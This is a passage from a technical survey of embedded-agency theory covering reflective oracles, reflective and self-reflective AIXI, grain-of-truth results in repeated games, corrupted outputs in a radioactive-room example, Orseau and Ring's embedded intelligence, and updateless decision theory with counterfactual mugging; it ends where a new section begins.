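An oracle has to be right about programs whose behaviour depends on its answers, so it is not obvious that one exists. The proof by Fallenstein and colleagues starts from two infinite tables. One lists the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and the other lists the probability that each program outputs 1. The proof defines a correction that applies to any pair of tables. A query's entry becomes 1 if the program's probability in the second table is above the query's threshold, 0 if it is below, and any probability if the two are equal. A program's entry becomes the value of whatever its next step leads to. If that step is a coin flip or a query, the entry becomes the weighted average of the possible results, and for a query the weights come from the first table.

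A reflective oracle is a pair of tables that is among its own permitted corrections. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a pair exists if the permitted corrections vary suitably and always form a set without gaps. Randomising removes the gaps. For the contrary program, the corrected answer is 1 when $q$ is below one half and 0 when $q$ is above it, so an oracle restricted to definite answers could never give an answer equal to its own correction. A randomising oracle can answer with $q=1/2$, where every probability is a permitted correction, including one half itself.

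This proof does not show how to find an oracle, but *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a search procedure for one. At stage $k$, a computer fills in answers to the first $k$ queries, rounded to multiples of $2^{-k}$, and checks them by running the programs involved for $k$ steps. If the answers pass, it refines them and adds another query. If no refinement passes, it backtracks. Each stage has finitely many options, so the computer returns to each stage only finitely often, and its answers converge to a reflective oracle.

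Some reflective oracles are therefore limit computable, so no program can use reflective oracles in general to decide which programs halt. If one could, a contrary program could compute the oracle's coin-flip probability instead of querying it, and then reliably do the opposite.

### Reflective AIXI

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) uses the oracle to build a predictor that is one of its own hypotheses. The predictor draws a program at random according to prior weights and completes it so that it always returns a bit. It keeps the program with the probability that the program would have produced the history so far, and otherwise draws again. Then it outputs the program's next bit. Programs that fit the history well are kept more often, so this amounts to Bayesian updating. The predictor is itself a program that consults the oracle,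 so it is among the programs it can draw.

The predictor can therefore face a world that always produces the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability. It learns to give each bit a probability of one half, which is correct because the oracle's coin flips then determine the world's bits. More generally, its predictions converge to the true probabilities in every world that a program with the oracle can generate.

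To choose between outputs $a$ and $b$, the agent must compare their values, and approximations can never establish that two values are exactly equal. Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the problem with a program $E$ that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac12\big(Q(a)-Q(b)+1\big).$$

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds one half, and outputs $a$ if the answer is 1 and $b$ if it is 0. In the five-and-ten problem, with a reward of 1 for the ten and 0.5 for the five, $E$ outputs 1 with probability 0.75, so the agent takes the ten. If the two outputs have equal value, the oracle may answer at random, and either one is optimal.

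The Löbian argument does not apply here. The world's program may contain the agent's program, but the agent calculates $Q(b)$ by running a version of the world in which $b$ replaces its output. Fallenstein and colleagues describe this as causal decision theory, and they assume that the agent already has this version of the world. Reflective AIXI is given it by stipulation, just as AIXI is. Its environments may now contain equally powerful agents that run its own program, but the output it is currently choosing still comes from outside the hypothesis.

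The larger class of hypotheses does not make the agent harder to compute. Leike and colleagues prove that in every environment in the class, a program with the oracle can follow an optimal policy, usually one that chooses randomly between tied actions. If the oracle is limit computable, so is the policy, whereas Leike and Hutter showed that ordinary AIXI is not limit computable.

### Matching pennies and the grain of truth

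Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in a repeated game come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone, if each gives positive prior weight to the strategies the others actually follow. For decades, the only classes of strategies known to meet this condition were small. One such class, for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, contains the strategies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until somebody defects, and defect from then on. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is also in the class. But if tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last output, is added, some best responses fall outside the class.

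The class of policies that programs can compute with a reflective oracle contains every computable policy and also the best responses to beliefs about the class. Matching pennies shows how this is possible. Player 1 gets a reward of 1 if the pennies match, and player 2 gets a reward of 1 if they differ. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the probabilities that the two players show $a$. Showing $a$ is worth $s_2$ to player 1 and showing $b$ is worth $1-s_2$, so the program $E$ outputs 1 with probability $s_2$ for player 1 and, by the same reasoning, with probability $1-s_1$ for player 2. Player 1 asks the oracle whether $s_2$ exceeds one half, and player 2 asks whether $1-s_1$ does. If $s_2$ were above one half, player 1 would always show $a$, player 2 would then always show $b$, and $s_2$ would be zero. The only consistent answers make both probabilities one half, which is the game's Nash equilibrium.

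Neither player tries to randomise. Suppose player 1's payoff for winning with $b$ were only 0.5. Player 1 would be indifferent when $s_2 = 0.5(1-s_2)$, so the oracle would have to make player 2 show $a$ with probability $1/3$, even though player 2's own payoffs have not changed.

The players above know each other's programs, but Wyeth and colleagues prove a result for players who know the game and have to learn each other's strategies. If each player models its opponents with a mixture that dominates the whole class of strategies, and responds optimally, then with probability one their play comes close to that of an approximate equilibrium. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* had asserted something similar without constructing the class, and had unnecessarily required the players to know that the others are Bayesian.

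Several impossibility theorems seemed to rule out such a result. One, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every random policy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic policy that only picks outputs to which the random policy gives at least some fixed positive probability. The reflective class contains a random policy with no such deterministic counterpart. At step $t$, it queries the oracle about the $t$-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, and at the step matching its position, it picks an output that the random policy never gives.

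Dean Foster and Peyton Young argue differently, adding a small random real number to each payoff. Exact ties then have probability zero, so rational players never randomise and cannot all predict each other. But the reflective class is countable and leaves out most games with such payoffs. The oracle can also complete programs that never stop in different ways, with enough freedom to make the actions each player randomises between exactly equal in value.

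Without knowledge of the game, a grain of truth is not enough. In an example by Leike and colleagues, player 1 repeats the outputs *a*, *a*, *b* forever and player 2 always shows *a*. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins the rest. Player 1 could win every round by always showing *a*, and player 2 could win every round by repeating *b*, *b*, *a*. Both learn to predict their rewards accurately, but neither changes its routine because each has a dogmatic prior under which departing from it looks worse.

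Thompson sampling solves this. If every agent uses it, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that an agent is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response tends to one, even if it did not know at first that other agents existed. The proof by Wyeth and colleagues needs prior weights that sum to one and that a program can compute to any precision, so it does not cover Solomonoff's weights $2^{-K}$.

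### A policy class that contains Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI needs a policy class that contains its own policy, and adding that policy by hand does not work in general. Wyeth and colleagues instead start by defining the class as all policies that programs can compute with the oracle.

Their self-model is a program that averages the policies in the class. To update the weights, it has to divide by the probability that it gave to the outputs so far, so it needs to know its own earlier predictions. It gets them by asking the oracle about its own code on shorter histories, which avoids a loop because the oracle's answer does not require the program to run itself. The completed program $\zeta$ satisfies

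$$\zeta(\text{outputs}\,\|\,\text{percepts})\;\ge\; w_\pi\,\pi(\text{outputs}\,\|\,\text{percepts})$$

for every policy $\pi$ in the class. This method, unlike drawing and rejecting programs, also works for the weights $2^{-K}$.

Self-AIXI then estimates the value of each output with its self-model $\zeta$ and uses the oracle to pick the best, breaking ties at random. That procedure is a program with access to the oracle, so the policy was in the class of policies from the start. If the policy has weight $2^{-100}$ and never meets a tie, the product of the probabilities that $\zeta$ gives to its actual outputs never falls below $2^{-100}$. The self-model can therefore give the actual output a probability of one half or less at most 100 times.

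The theorem holds for environments that need no oracle and for those that use the same oracle as the agent. It removes one assumption from the argument that Self-AIXI approaches AIXI, but the argument still needs the off-policy condition.

### A predictor over programs that consult it

Meulemans and colleagues propose an alternative to the general oracle, which they call a reflective universal inductor. It is a joint mixture over programs $M$ that print whole histories of outputs and percepts, and these programs may consult the mixture itself:

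$$\rho=\sum_M w_M\,\lambda_M^{\tau}$$

The oracle $\tau$ answers only questions about $\rho$. When asked whether $\rho(b\mid h)$ exceeds $p$, it returns 1 if $\rho(b\mid h) > p$, 0 if $\rho(b\mid h) < p$, and possibly a random answer if the two are equal.

Suppose that a contrary program, which asks whether $\rho$ gives the next bit 1 a probability above one half and prints the reverse, has a weight of 0.4. The other programs together have a weight of 0.6 and give the bit 1 a probability of 0.6, whatever the oracle answers. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, then

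$$\rho(1\mid h)=0.6\times0.6+0.4\,(1-q).$$

With $q=1$ the prediction is 0.36, which requires the answer 0, and with $q=0$ it is 0.76, which requires the answer 1. The consistent solution is $q=0.65$, which makes the prediction exactly 0.5. If the other programs gave the bit 1 a probability of 0.9, the prediction would be at least 0.54, so the oracle would answer 1 and the contrary program would print 0. The inductor has to randomise only when the contrary program's output can determine which side of 0.5 the prediction falls on.

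A reflective oracle answers questions about any program, and the predictor has to be built from it. The inductor is itself the predictor, which is closer to how people use a trained sequence model. The two also differ when some programs never print another bit. If those programs have a total weight of 0.2, a reflective oracle arbitrarily assigns that probability to 0 or 1, whereas the inductor leaves it out, so its predictions for the two bits sum to 0.8. Meulemans and colleagues regard leaving it out as closer in spirit to Solomonoff's mixture, but they note that the arbitrary additions do not stop a predictor built from a reflective oracle from converging.

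The inductor also has drawbacks. All agents that use it must have the same prior, while a single reflective oracle can serve agents with different priors. Before printing each bit, a program must also set a limit on the number of queries it will make, without consulting the oracle. The existence proof relies on this restriction, but the restriction rules out exact planning over an infinite future. The agents can therefore plan only a fixed number of steps ahead and must rely on prediction for everything after that.

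Meulemans and colleagues prove that at least one such oracle, together with its inductor, exists for every prior that a program can approximate from below. They also prove that the inductor's predictions converge to the truth, with probability one, in every universe that one of these programs generates, including those where several agents use the inductor to predict each other and themselves. The researchers do not know whether a given prior has only one inductor.

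### Learning percepts when the outputs follow no rule

Without an oracle, the joint mixture had trouble with an environment that just copies each output into the percept. Normalising solved this problem in the deterministic case, but the stochastic case remained open.

Kusum shows that a universal predictor built with a reflective oracle avoids the problem in both cases. Its hypotheses can use the predictor's own forecasts, so one of them applies the copying rule to every percept and repeats the predictor's forecast for every output. This hypothesis does as well as the predictor on the outputs, so their performance can differ only on the percepts. The predictor dominates this hypothesis, which limits how badly the predictor can do on the percepts in total.

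The argument needs no assumption about what generates the outputs. If the rule takes 20 bits to describe, the predictor's probability for the percept is off by more than 0.1 on, in expectation, at most about 690 steps, ignoring a constant. The same bound holds if the percept copies the output only nine times in ten. Kusum does not settle the stochastic question for the ordinary mixture.

Kusum brings the two constructions closer together by building a predictor that provably dominates the reflective class and whose forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis in it. Access to this predictor can therefore replace access to the oracle when describing the class. Dominance alone does not guarantee that a predictor's forecasts are enough to compute every hypothesis, and it is unknown whether the standard reflective predictor's forecasts are.

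### Which oracle, and who shares it

More than one oracle satisfies the definition. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the oracle's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no). The definition allows the oracle to always answer 1 to this query, always answer 0, or flip a fair coin.

This freedom can determine how well agents do. Suppose two agents each receive 1 if their outputs match and 0 otherwise. They are in equilibrium if both output *a*, if both output *b*, or if each flips a coin, which gives an expected reward of only 0.5. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that for every equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle produces it. The agents' preferences and programs are the same in all three cases, so the choice of oracle alone determines whether each agent receives 1 or an expected 0.5.

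If one agent consulted an oracle that selects *a* and the other consulted one that selects *b*, their actions would not match, though each would be certain that they would. Learning might not correct this, because a program that uses a different oracle may not be in the first agent's hypothesis class. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that all players share an oracle. They think the assumption makes more sense for one agent modelling itself and its environment and, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. An agent can use an oracle even in a world that has none, since its hypothesis class includes every computable environment whichever oracle it uses.

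The computation is far beyond any machine. The search for a limit-computable oracle already has about $10^{30}$ ways to answer the first ten queries, and no stage guarantees that its answers are final. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor acknowledge that the real world contains no reflective oracles. They expect that real systems will need uncertainty about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors, and an oracle removes that uncertainty by assumption.

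### Values for outputs that never occur

An oracle can report what a program would return after any history, including one the program would never produce, but an agent may still not know what an alternative output would lead to. Leike and colleagues prove that players who know the game and each other's policies respond optimally even after histories that never occur. Players who have to learn these things generally do not, because they get no information about the parts of the game they avoid.

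The oracle can give the exact reward each environment would produce after an output *b*, but it does not identify the true environment. If the agent never outputs *b*, the value it assigns to *b* can still depend on the prior, as it did for AIXI.

With a joint mixture, the true universe contributes nothing to the value of *b* if the agent never emits *b* in it. The universe's program may still return a percept when given a history containing *b*, but another program could describe the same universe and return a different percept. In Kusum's definitions, predictions after a history of probability zero are arbitrary, because changing them does not change the probability of any history.

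## Self-reflective AIXI and outputs that get corrupted

Joint AIXI has one mixture for outputs and percepts, but it plans as if it will choose every later output well. Self-AIXI predicts its later outputs, but it keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. In July 2025 Wyeth combined the two designs and used a reflective oracle to put the agent among its own hypotheses. He calls the result self-reflective AIXI. With $\rho$ as the oracle version of the joint mixture, its policy is

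$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_a\;\mathbb{E}_\rho\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}r_k\;\Big|\;h,a\Big]$$

Given the history and the output the agent is considering, $\rho$ predicts everything that follows, including the agent's later outputs. A program with the oracle can follow the agent's policy, so $\rho$ already contains a universe that includes it, and the usual convergence theorem holds along the agent's own history. Meulemans and colleagues independently developed a joint mixture with a grain of truth and study nearly the same agent.

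Wyeth asks how an agent with unlimited computation should act when it is part of its world. He leaves out computing limits because some problems of embeddedness, such as a world that interferes with the agent's outputs, seem to have little to do with them. He admits that this risks building a "theory of nothing", since any agent inside a computationally bounded universe is bounded too.

### One mixture or two

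Self-AIXI multiplies an environment mixture $\xi$ by a self-model $\zeta$. Without an oracle, as Wyeth and Hutter showed, a joint mixture can predict percepts much worse than $\xi$ does. With an oracle, Wyeth finds that the joint mixture and the product agree up to a constant factor:

$$\rho(h)\ge c_1\,\xi(e\,\|\,a)\,\zeta(a\,\|\,e),\qquad \xi(e\,\|\,a)\,\zeta(a\,\|\,e)\ge c_2\,\rho(h)$$

The first inequality holds because a program can draw each output from $\zeta$ and each percept from $\xi$. The product of $\zeta$ and $\xi$ is therefore one of the universes in $\rho$, and $c_1$ is its prior weight. The second holds because one program can use only the percept predictions of $\rho$, which gives an environment in the class that $\xi$ mixes over, and another can use only the output predictions of $\rho$, which gives a policy in the class that $\zeta$ mixes over. The constant $c_2$ is the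 product of the prior weights of these two programs. The oracle is essential here because it gives programs access to the conditional probabilities of $\rho$.

If $c_2$ is $2^{-40}$, the product gives every history, however long, at least $2^{-40}$ times the probability that $\rho$ gives it. Each mixture has a grain of truth whenever the other does, so both come to predict the actual history correctly. Self-AIXI can learn that its outputs carry information about the world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that its own outputs don't. Wyeth describes the difference as essentially an inductive bias.

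Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal joint prior always links the agent's policy to its environment to some degree. Two copies of a 1,000-bit program take little more than 1,000 bits to describe, while two unrelated programs of that length take about 2,000. The prior gives more weight to shorter descriptions, so it favours universes in which other agents resemble the one making the prediction.

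Two agents whose probabilities differ by at most a constant factor can still choose differently, even at the first step. In the example with two universes, the joint mixture gives probability 0.45 to universe 1 with output *a*, 0.05 to universe 1 with *b*, 0.05 to universe 2 with *a* and 0.45 to universe 2 with *b*. If the agent and its environment were independent, each combination would have probability 0.25. The two assignments differ by at most a factor of five on any combination, yet the joint mixture favours *a* and the independent one favours *b*.

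The constants limit how much the two mixtures can disagree in total over any single history, so the mixtures eventually come to agree on the actual history. They may still disagree about outputs that the agent never emits.

### A robot in a radioactive room

AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will control all its later outputs. Wyeth illustrates the danger of this assumption with an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in the robot's hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into such a room, planning each time to behave properly.

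Suppose in each round the robot can clean the corridor for a reward of 0.5 or enter the room. In the room, the output "clean" earns 1 and the output "wander" earns 0. The robot always chooses to clean there, but radiation changes the output to "wander" 80 per cent of the time. If AIXI's history records the outputs actually emitted, after any change by radiation, every reward fits a simple environment in which cleaning earns 1 and wandering earns 0. AIXI therefore values the room at 1 and keeps entering, although its average reward there is 0.2.

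A self-predicting agent can treat the same outputs as evidence about itself. If it starts with a weight of 0.99 on the hypothesis that it cleans 95 per cent of the time once inside, and 0.01 on the hypothesis that it cleans 20 per cent of the time, the room is worth 0.94. Each time the robot wanders, the odds of the second hypothesis grow by a factor of 0.80/0.05 = 16. If it wanders on its first two visits, the room's value falls to 0.85 and then to 0.41, and the robot stays in the corridor. If the percepts include a radiation reading, the agent can also learn to expect trouble in other rooms with high readings.

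This caution can be mistaken. In a safe room, a robot that wanders 5 per cent of the time has one chance in 400 of doing so on both of its first two visits. If it did, it would stay out for good, because nothing it does in the corridor would correct its belief.

Wyeth describes such interference with a corruption function $f$, which takes the history and the chosen output and gives the probability of each output that might be emitted. He assumes that a program with the oracle can compute $f$, the environment and the policy. He also assumes that every output always has at least some fixed chance of being emitted, so corruption makes the agent explore even when it does not choose to. Under these assumptions, the agent's estimated values converge to the true ones, which account for the corruption of its later outputs.

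In a stricter version, Wyeth allows two kinds of situation. In some, $f$ ignores the agent's choice, so the agent has no control. In others, $f$ may replace the chosen output, but each alternative has a probability below $1/|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of outputs. The chosen output is then still the most likely one, so the agent should still choose the output with the highest value. With two outputs, the corruption must flip the choice less than half the time.

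That condition fails when the agent's wires are crossed. Suppose the left button gives a reward of 1, the right button gives 0, and the wiring presses the wrong button 99 per cent of the time. Self-reflective AIXI learns from the emitted outputs that the left button gives more reward, so it chooses left and receives 0.01 on average.

The variant of AIXI that recomputes its past outputs handles this case better. Wyeth now calls it hardened AIXI, after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. Its history shows that choosing left usually earns nothing, so it can learn to choose right. It can also learn to avoid the radioactive room, because its history shows that choosing to clean there usually earns nothing. The table gives the results after enough experience.

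| Agent | Estimated value of the room | Average reward with crossed wires |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, with emitted outputs in its history | 1 | 0.01 |
| Hardened AIXI | 0.2 | 0.99 |
| Self-reflective AIXI | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Wyeth considers self-reflective AIXI's answer reasonable, because a decision theory should identify the best output for an agent that controls its output. The agent still loses almost every reward, and an engineer would probably prefer hardened AIXI in this case. But hardened AIXI doesn't model how it makes its own choices, so it never treats them as evidence about other agents that run the same program.

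### The Heating Up game

Wyeth offers the robot partly as a replacement for an older example, the Heating Up game, which Soares (2015) introduced in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*. In this game, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but working out how to do it requires a great deal of computation. A thermometer on the box detects heat from the agent's hardware and destroys the prizes if it gets too hot. The possible rewards are therefore 0, 1 and 10.

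Soares argues that no pairing of an agent with an AIXI-style environment can represent this game. If two agents both output X, but one computed it slowly and stayed cool while the other overheated, the first should get 10 and the second 0. An environment that receives only the agents' outputs has to treat them the same way.

Wyeth doesn't find the example convincing. If an approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it will learn how they affect the world, including the heat they produce. If it doesn't control them, the game is unfair to it, though with some experience of similar situations it could still predict that it will heat up. Which case applies depends on where one draws the boundary around the agent.

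A reader had raised a related point in a 2015 comment on Soares's announcement of *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models*, suggesting that the agent's observations include data from heat sensors (So8res, 2015). Soares agreed that an agent might then succeed, but doubted that AIXI*tl* would, because it cannot consider limiting its computation for a few steps. His main complaint was that nobody knew how to score agents on problems where their physical form matters.

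Sensors and control over computation resolve the doubt about whether a machine could learn to play the game. But they don't supply the scoring rule that Soares wanted, and they don't help ideal AIXI or self-reflective AIXI, because neither has an output that means "think less".

In Wyeth's improved version, the heat damages the agent's hardware, so the agent emits outputs it didn't intend. AIXI would not learn to expect this because it plans its later outputs rather than predicting them. Self-reflective AIXI could learn to expect it, as in the radioactive room.

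### Trusting oneself to keep optimising

An agent that predicts its later outputs can also be too doubtful of itself, as sink or swim showed. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough confidence in its own method would be nearly optimal. His theorem concerns a deterministic environment $\mu$ and assumes that

$$\rho\ge(1-\delta)\,\mu^{\pi_S}$$

where $\mu^{\pi_S}$ is the universe in which self-reflective AIXI acts in $\mu$. The agent is thus nearly certain of its environment and of its own method, which is to keep emitting the output with the highest estimated value. The theorem states that for every $\varepsilon$ there is a $\delta$ small enough to keep the agent's value within $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable.

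The assumption does not refer to how well the agent performs. Under this assumption, evidence of corruption could still overturn the agent's belief in its own control. Wyeth finds the assumption much more transparent than the off-policy condition in the work on Self-AIXI.

To extend the guarantee to all later times, Wyeth also assumes that discounting is geometric and that there is always a single best output. Otherwise, ties would reduce the agent's confidence in $\mu^{\pi_S}$. Suppose the odds in favour of $\mu^{\pi_S}$ are 1,000 to 1 and the agent breaks ten two-way ties with fair coin flips. A rival hypothesis that predicted all ten results would gain a factor of 1,024, making the odds about even.

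The proof starts from the case in which the agent's beliefs are exactly right. If the agent values every output correctly and always emits the best one, the value of each history equals the value of the best output at that point, which is the equation that defines optimal behaviour. Wyeth wanted to show that a small error in the beliefs causes only a small loss. His proof first expands the agent's estimated values into a chain of maxima like the one in AIXI's formula.

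That step fails because the agent may underestimate the values of outputs it does not emit, so the chain of maxima can be wrong. Wyeth has added a notice that the theorem is "currently broken". He thinks cooperative oracles might repair it, but he doesn't believe it is true as stated.

A one-time version of sink or swim shows how the failure can happen. Staying ashore is worth 0.5, swimming 1 and sinking 0. Suppose $\mu^{\pi_S}$ has weight 0.999 and the remaining 0.001 belongs to a universe in which the agent always jumps and then sinks 99 per cent of the time. If self-reflective AIXI stays ashore, jumping has probability zero under $\mu^{\pi_S}$. Conditioning on a jump then leaves only the other universe, where jumping is worth 0.01, so the agent does stay ashore. It loses half of the achievable value. A smaller $\delta$ would not help, because conditioning on a jump removes $\mu^{\pi_S}$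 whatever its weight.

The opposite behaviour is equally consistent. If the agent jumps, $\mu^{\pi_S}$ assigns probability one to jumping and remains in the mixture. Once in the water, the agent swims because swimming yields more reward, so jumping has a value of about 0.999 and the agent jumps. The beliefs, the prior weights and the agent's program are the same in both cases, and only the oracle's answers differ. A cooperative oracle might therefore help, if it reliably selected the better of the two solutions.

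There is no sign of a repair so far. As of August 2026, there was none in the titles on Wyeth's page of posts, *Cole Wyeth*, though the posts themselves could contain one. The closest result is Kim and Lee's theorem that Self-AIXI becomes nearly optimal if it occasionally emits random outputs. They developed it partly in response to Wyeth's criticism of the off-policy condition, and it relies on the data from those outputs instead of the trust that Wyeth's theorem relies on.

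Kim and Lee's random outputs have the same form as Wyeth's noisy corruption. Their proof concerns separate mixtures for the agent and the environment, but it mainly requires that the mixtures' combined predictions converge to the truth. The predictions of a joint mixture with a grain of truth also converge, so it seems feasible to prove a similar theorem for self-reflective AIXI.

### Reading one's own code

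An agent that is part of the world might come across its own source code. Wyeth supposes that it would then become certain of its later decisions. Considering any other output would then seem to require conditioning on something impossible. He answers that $\rho$ never gives a finite history probability zero, so the agent never divides by zero. But learning can push some probabilities very close to zero. He leaves open what happens then, and the problem still lacks a precise statement.

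Very unlikely hypotheses can mislead the agent. Suppose it has read its code and is almost certain that this code runs correctly and will emit *a*, which gives a reward of 0.5. In fact, *b* would give a reward of 1. The agent also considers two other hypotheses, each of which gives *b* a probability of one half. The first, with a weight of one in a million, is that a hardware fault has scrambled the output and reduced the reward to zero. The second, with a weight of one in a billion, is that the code belongs to a different machine and the rewards are normal. Conditioning on *b* leaves only these two hypotheses, with the fault 1,000 times as likely, so the expected reward for *b* is about 0.001 and the agent emits *a*. Further evidence that the code is genuine and the hardware is sound may not help, because it could make both hypotheses a thousand times less likely and leave the odds between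 them unchanged.

The result resembles the five-and-ten problem, although the agent doesn't search for proofs. Its low estimate for *b* makes it emit *a*, and emitting *a* leaves the estimate unchanged. The output depends on the oracle's answers as well as the code. If those answers made the agent emit *b*, conditioning on *b* wouldn't rule out the hypothesis that the code runs correctly. The estimate for *b* would then be close to 1, and the agent would emit *b*.

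Slightly unreliable hardware can remove the problem. Suppose the agent also learns that its circuits flip one output in a thousand at random, without affecting the rewards. The hypothesis that the code runs normally now gives *b* a probability of 0.001, which is 2,000 times what the fault contributes. After conditioning on *b*, the agent is therefore still almost certain that the rewards are normal, so it values *b* at nearly 1 and chooses it.

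## Choosing a policy or a program instead of an output

An agent that has read its own code has trouble valuing an output that the code does not emit. One response is to evaluate a whole program or policy instead of a single output. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) evaluates programs by the future each would have if somebody placed it in the world. In updateless decision theory and infra-Bayesian physicalism, the agent still makes the choice, but it chooses a policy.

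### An initial program and its future

Orseau and Ring start with an agent that can rewrite itself. At each step, its program returns an output and the program to run next, and the environment returns an observation. They then move the agent's code and memory into the environment. The agent can now only propose its next program, and the environment determines which program runs next.

This makes the separate output channel redundant. An output is something in the agent's memory that affects the rest of the world, and an observation is a change that the rest of the world makes to that memory. At this stage, an outside machine with unlimited speed still runs the agent's code. In their final model, Orseau and Ring remove that machine too, so the environment computes the agent as it computes everything else.

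Let $x_t$ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at step $t$, so $x_1$ is the initial program. With the step numbers shifted by one, their definition is

$$x_1^*=\arg\max_{\ell(x_1)\le l}V(x_1),\qquad V(x_{1:t})=\sum_{x_{t+1}}\rho(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})\big(\gamma_{t+1}\,u(x_{1:t+1})+V(x_{1:t+1})\big)$$

Here $\rho$ is a belief about how the world develops, $u$ is a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights $\gamma_t$ sum to one. The formula needs the length limit $l$ because the best initial program might otherwise be infinitely long, but it needs no time limit because the environment determines how much computation the program gets.

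AIXI's formula maximizes at every step, but this one maximizes only once, over initial programs, and takes an expectation over everything afterwards. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The initial program is a pattern of cells, and the utility is 1 as long as one part of the pattern, the "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns called gliders may arrive from outside and destroy the heart.

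Suppose the steps after the start have weights 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. Pattern A's heart survives each step with probability 0.9, so A's value is 0.47. Pattern B builds a shield, so its heart survives each of the first two steps with probability only 0.8 but is safe from then on. Its value is 0.08 + 0.0576 + 0.5184 = 0.66, so B is the better initial program. B doesn't need to contain a description of the utility function, and its heart may drift away from the cells where it started.

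This method makes the five-and-ten problem easy. A program that takes the ten earns 10, and the proof-searching program earns 5. Each alternative is a different program, so nobody has to work out what a program would earn by doing something it does not do. The method can also score the Heating Up game, because it compares the programs and not only their outputs.

However, the same difficulty now applies to the programmers' choice of program. Orseau and Ring write that only the processes that define the initial program exercise genuine choice, and that the programmers are part of the environment too. A complete $\rho$ would predict which program they install, so it would be unclear what would have happened if they had installed a different one. The formula avoids this by treating the initial program as a free input, as AIXI treats every output.

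Wyeth and Hutter think the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Orseau and Ring themselves make an observation that supports this objection. For every agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and all others a reward of 1. Reversing the rewards makes any program the best one for some $\rho$, so the formula cannot determine a best program until somebody specifies $\rho$. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal mixture biased by existing knowledge, but they admit they lack insight into $\rho$, and they prove nothing about how the best program would behave.

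The objection is strong if the model is meant to explain how an agent should decide, but weaker if it is a standard for comparing finished programs, because such a standard does not have to describe how those programs work.

Orseau and Ring also leave self-reference to the winning program, which handles it to whatever extent is best in its environment. Anyone writing that program still has to solve the problem. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes follow-up work by Fallenstein and Soares on agents that use formal logic to reason about their future versions. A naively designed agent can put off an important task forever, because each version justifies waiting by proving that a later version will see to the task.

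### Counterfactual mugging

Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in 2009. A UDT agent chooses a mapping $f$ from all possible inputs to outputs:

$$f^*=\arg\max_f\sum_\lambda w_\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda\big(u\mid\text{the agent's program computes }f\big)$$

The weights $w_\lambda$ are the agent's initial weights. When an input $i$ arrives, the agent outputs $f^*(i)$ and does not use the input to revise the weights.

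In most problems, choosing a whole mapping from inputs to outputs gives the same outputs as ordinary updating. If the payoff after each input depends only on the output given to that input, the expected payoff splits into one part per input, and the best mapping assigns each input the output that an updating agent would choose. The two methods can differ when something in the world responds to what the agent would have done on another input.

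Counterfactual mugging, a problem devised by Vladimir Nesov, is the standard example. A reliable predictor flips a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the coin lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent must decide whether to pay after learning that the coin landed tails.

| Policy on tails | Payoff if heads | Payoff if tails | Value before the flip | Value after seeing tails |
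|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10,000 | −100 | 4,950 | −100 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that updates on tails refuses to pay, whether it then conditions on its output or intervenes on it, while UDT pays. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, paying has an expected value of $5{,}000p-50$ before the flip and refusing has an expected value of $5{,}000(1-p)$, so paying is better when $p$ exceeds 0.505, which is only slightly better than chance.

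The case for paying is that any agent that could bind itself before the flip would do so, and agents that pay become much richer over many such flips. The case against is that this agent knows the coin landed tails, so it gives up 100 for nothing. A UDT agent pays anyway, because paying is part of the best policy. In Newcomb's problem, it would likewise carry out the plan "look in the box, then take one box whatever is there", which the policy-evidential agent valued highly but would have abandoned after looking.

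UDT keeps its original weights after seeing tails, so its choice depends heavily on them and heads still influences it. If the agent started with only a 1 per cent probability of heads, it would still pay, since 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 is more than 0.99 × 100 = 99.

Dai's first version evaluated only the output for the input the agent had received. He replaced it in 2010 after finding cases in which copies of an agent have to coordinate. Suppose two copies receive the numbers 1 and 2, and each wins 10 if they emit different outputs. If copy 1 considers only its own output, it has no basis for choosing *a* over *b* until it knows what copy 2 will do, and copy 2 has the same problem. An agent that chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs can pick "*a* on 1, *b* on 2", and the copies will coordinate if they break ties in the same way. Choosing a mapping requires a much larger search. An agent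 with 20 binary observations has about a million possible inputs, so even with two outputs there are about $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ mappings.

### What follows from a mapping the program does not compute

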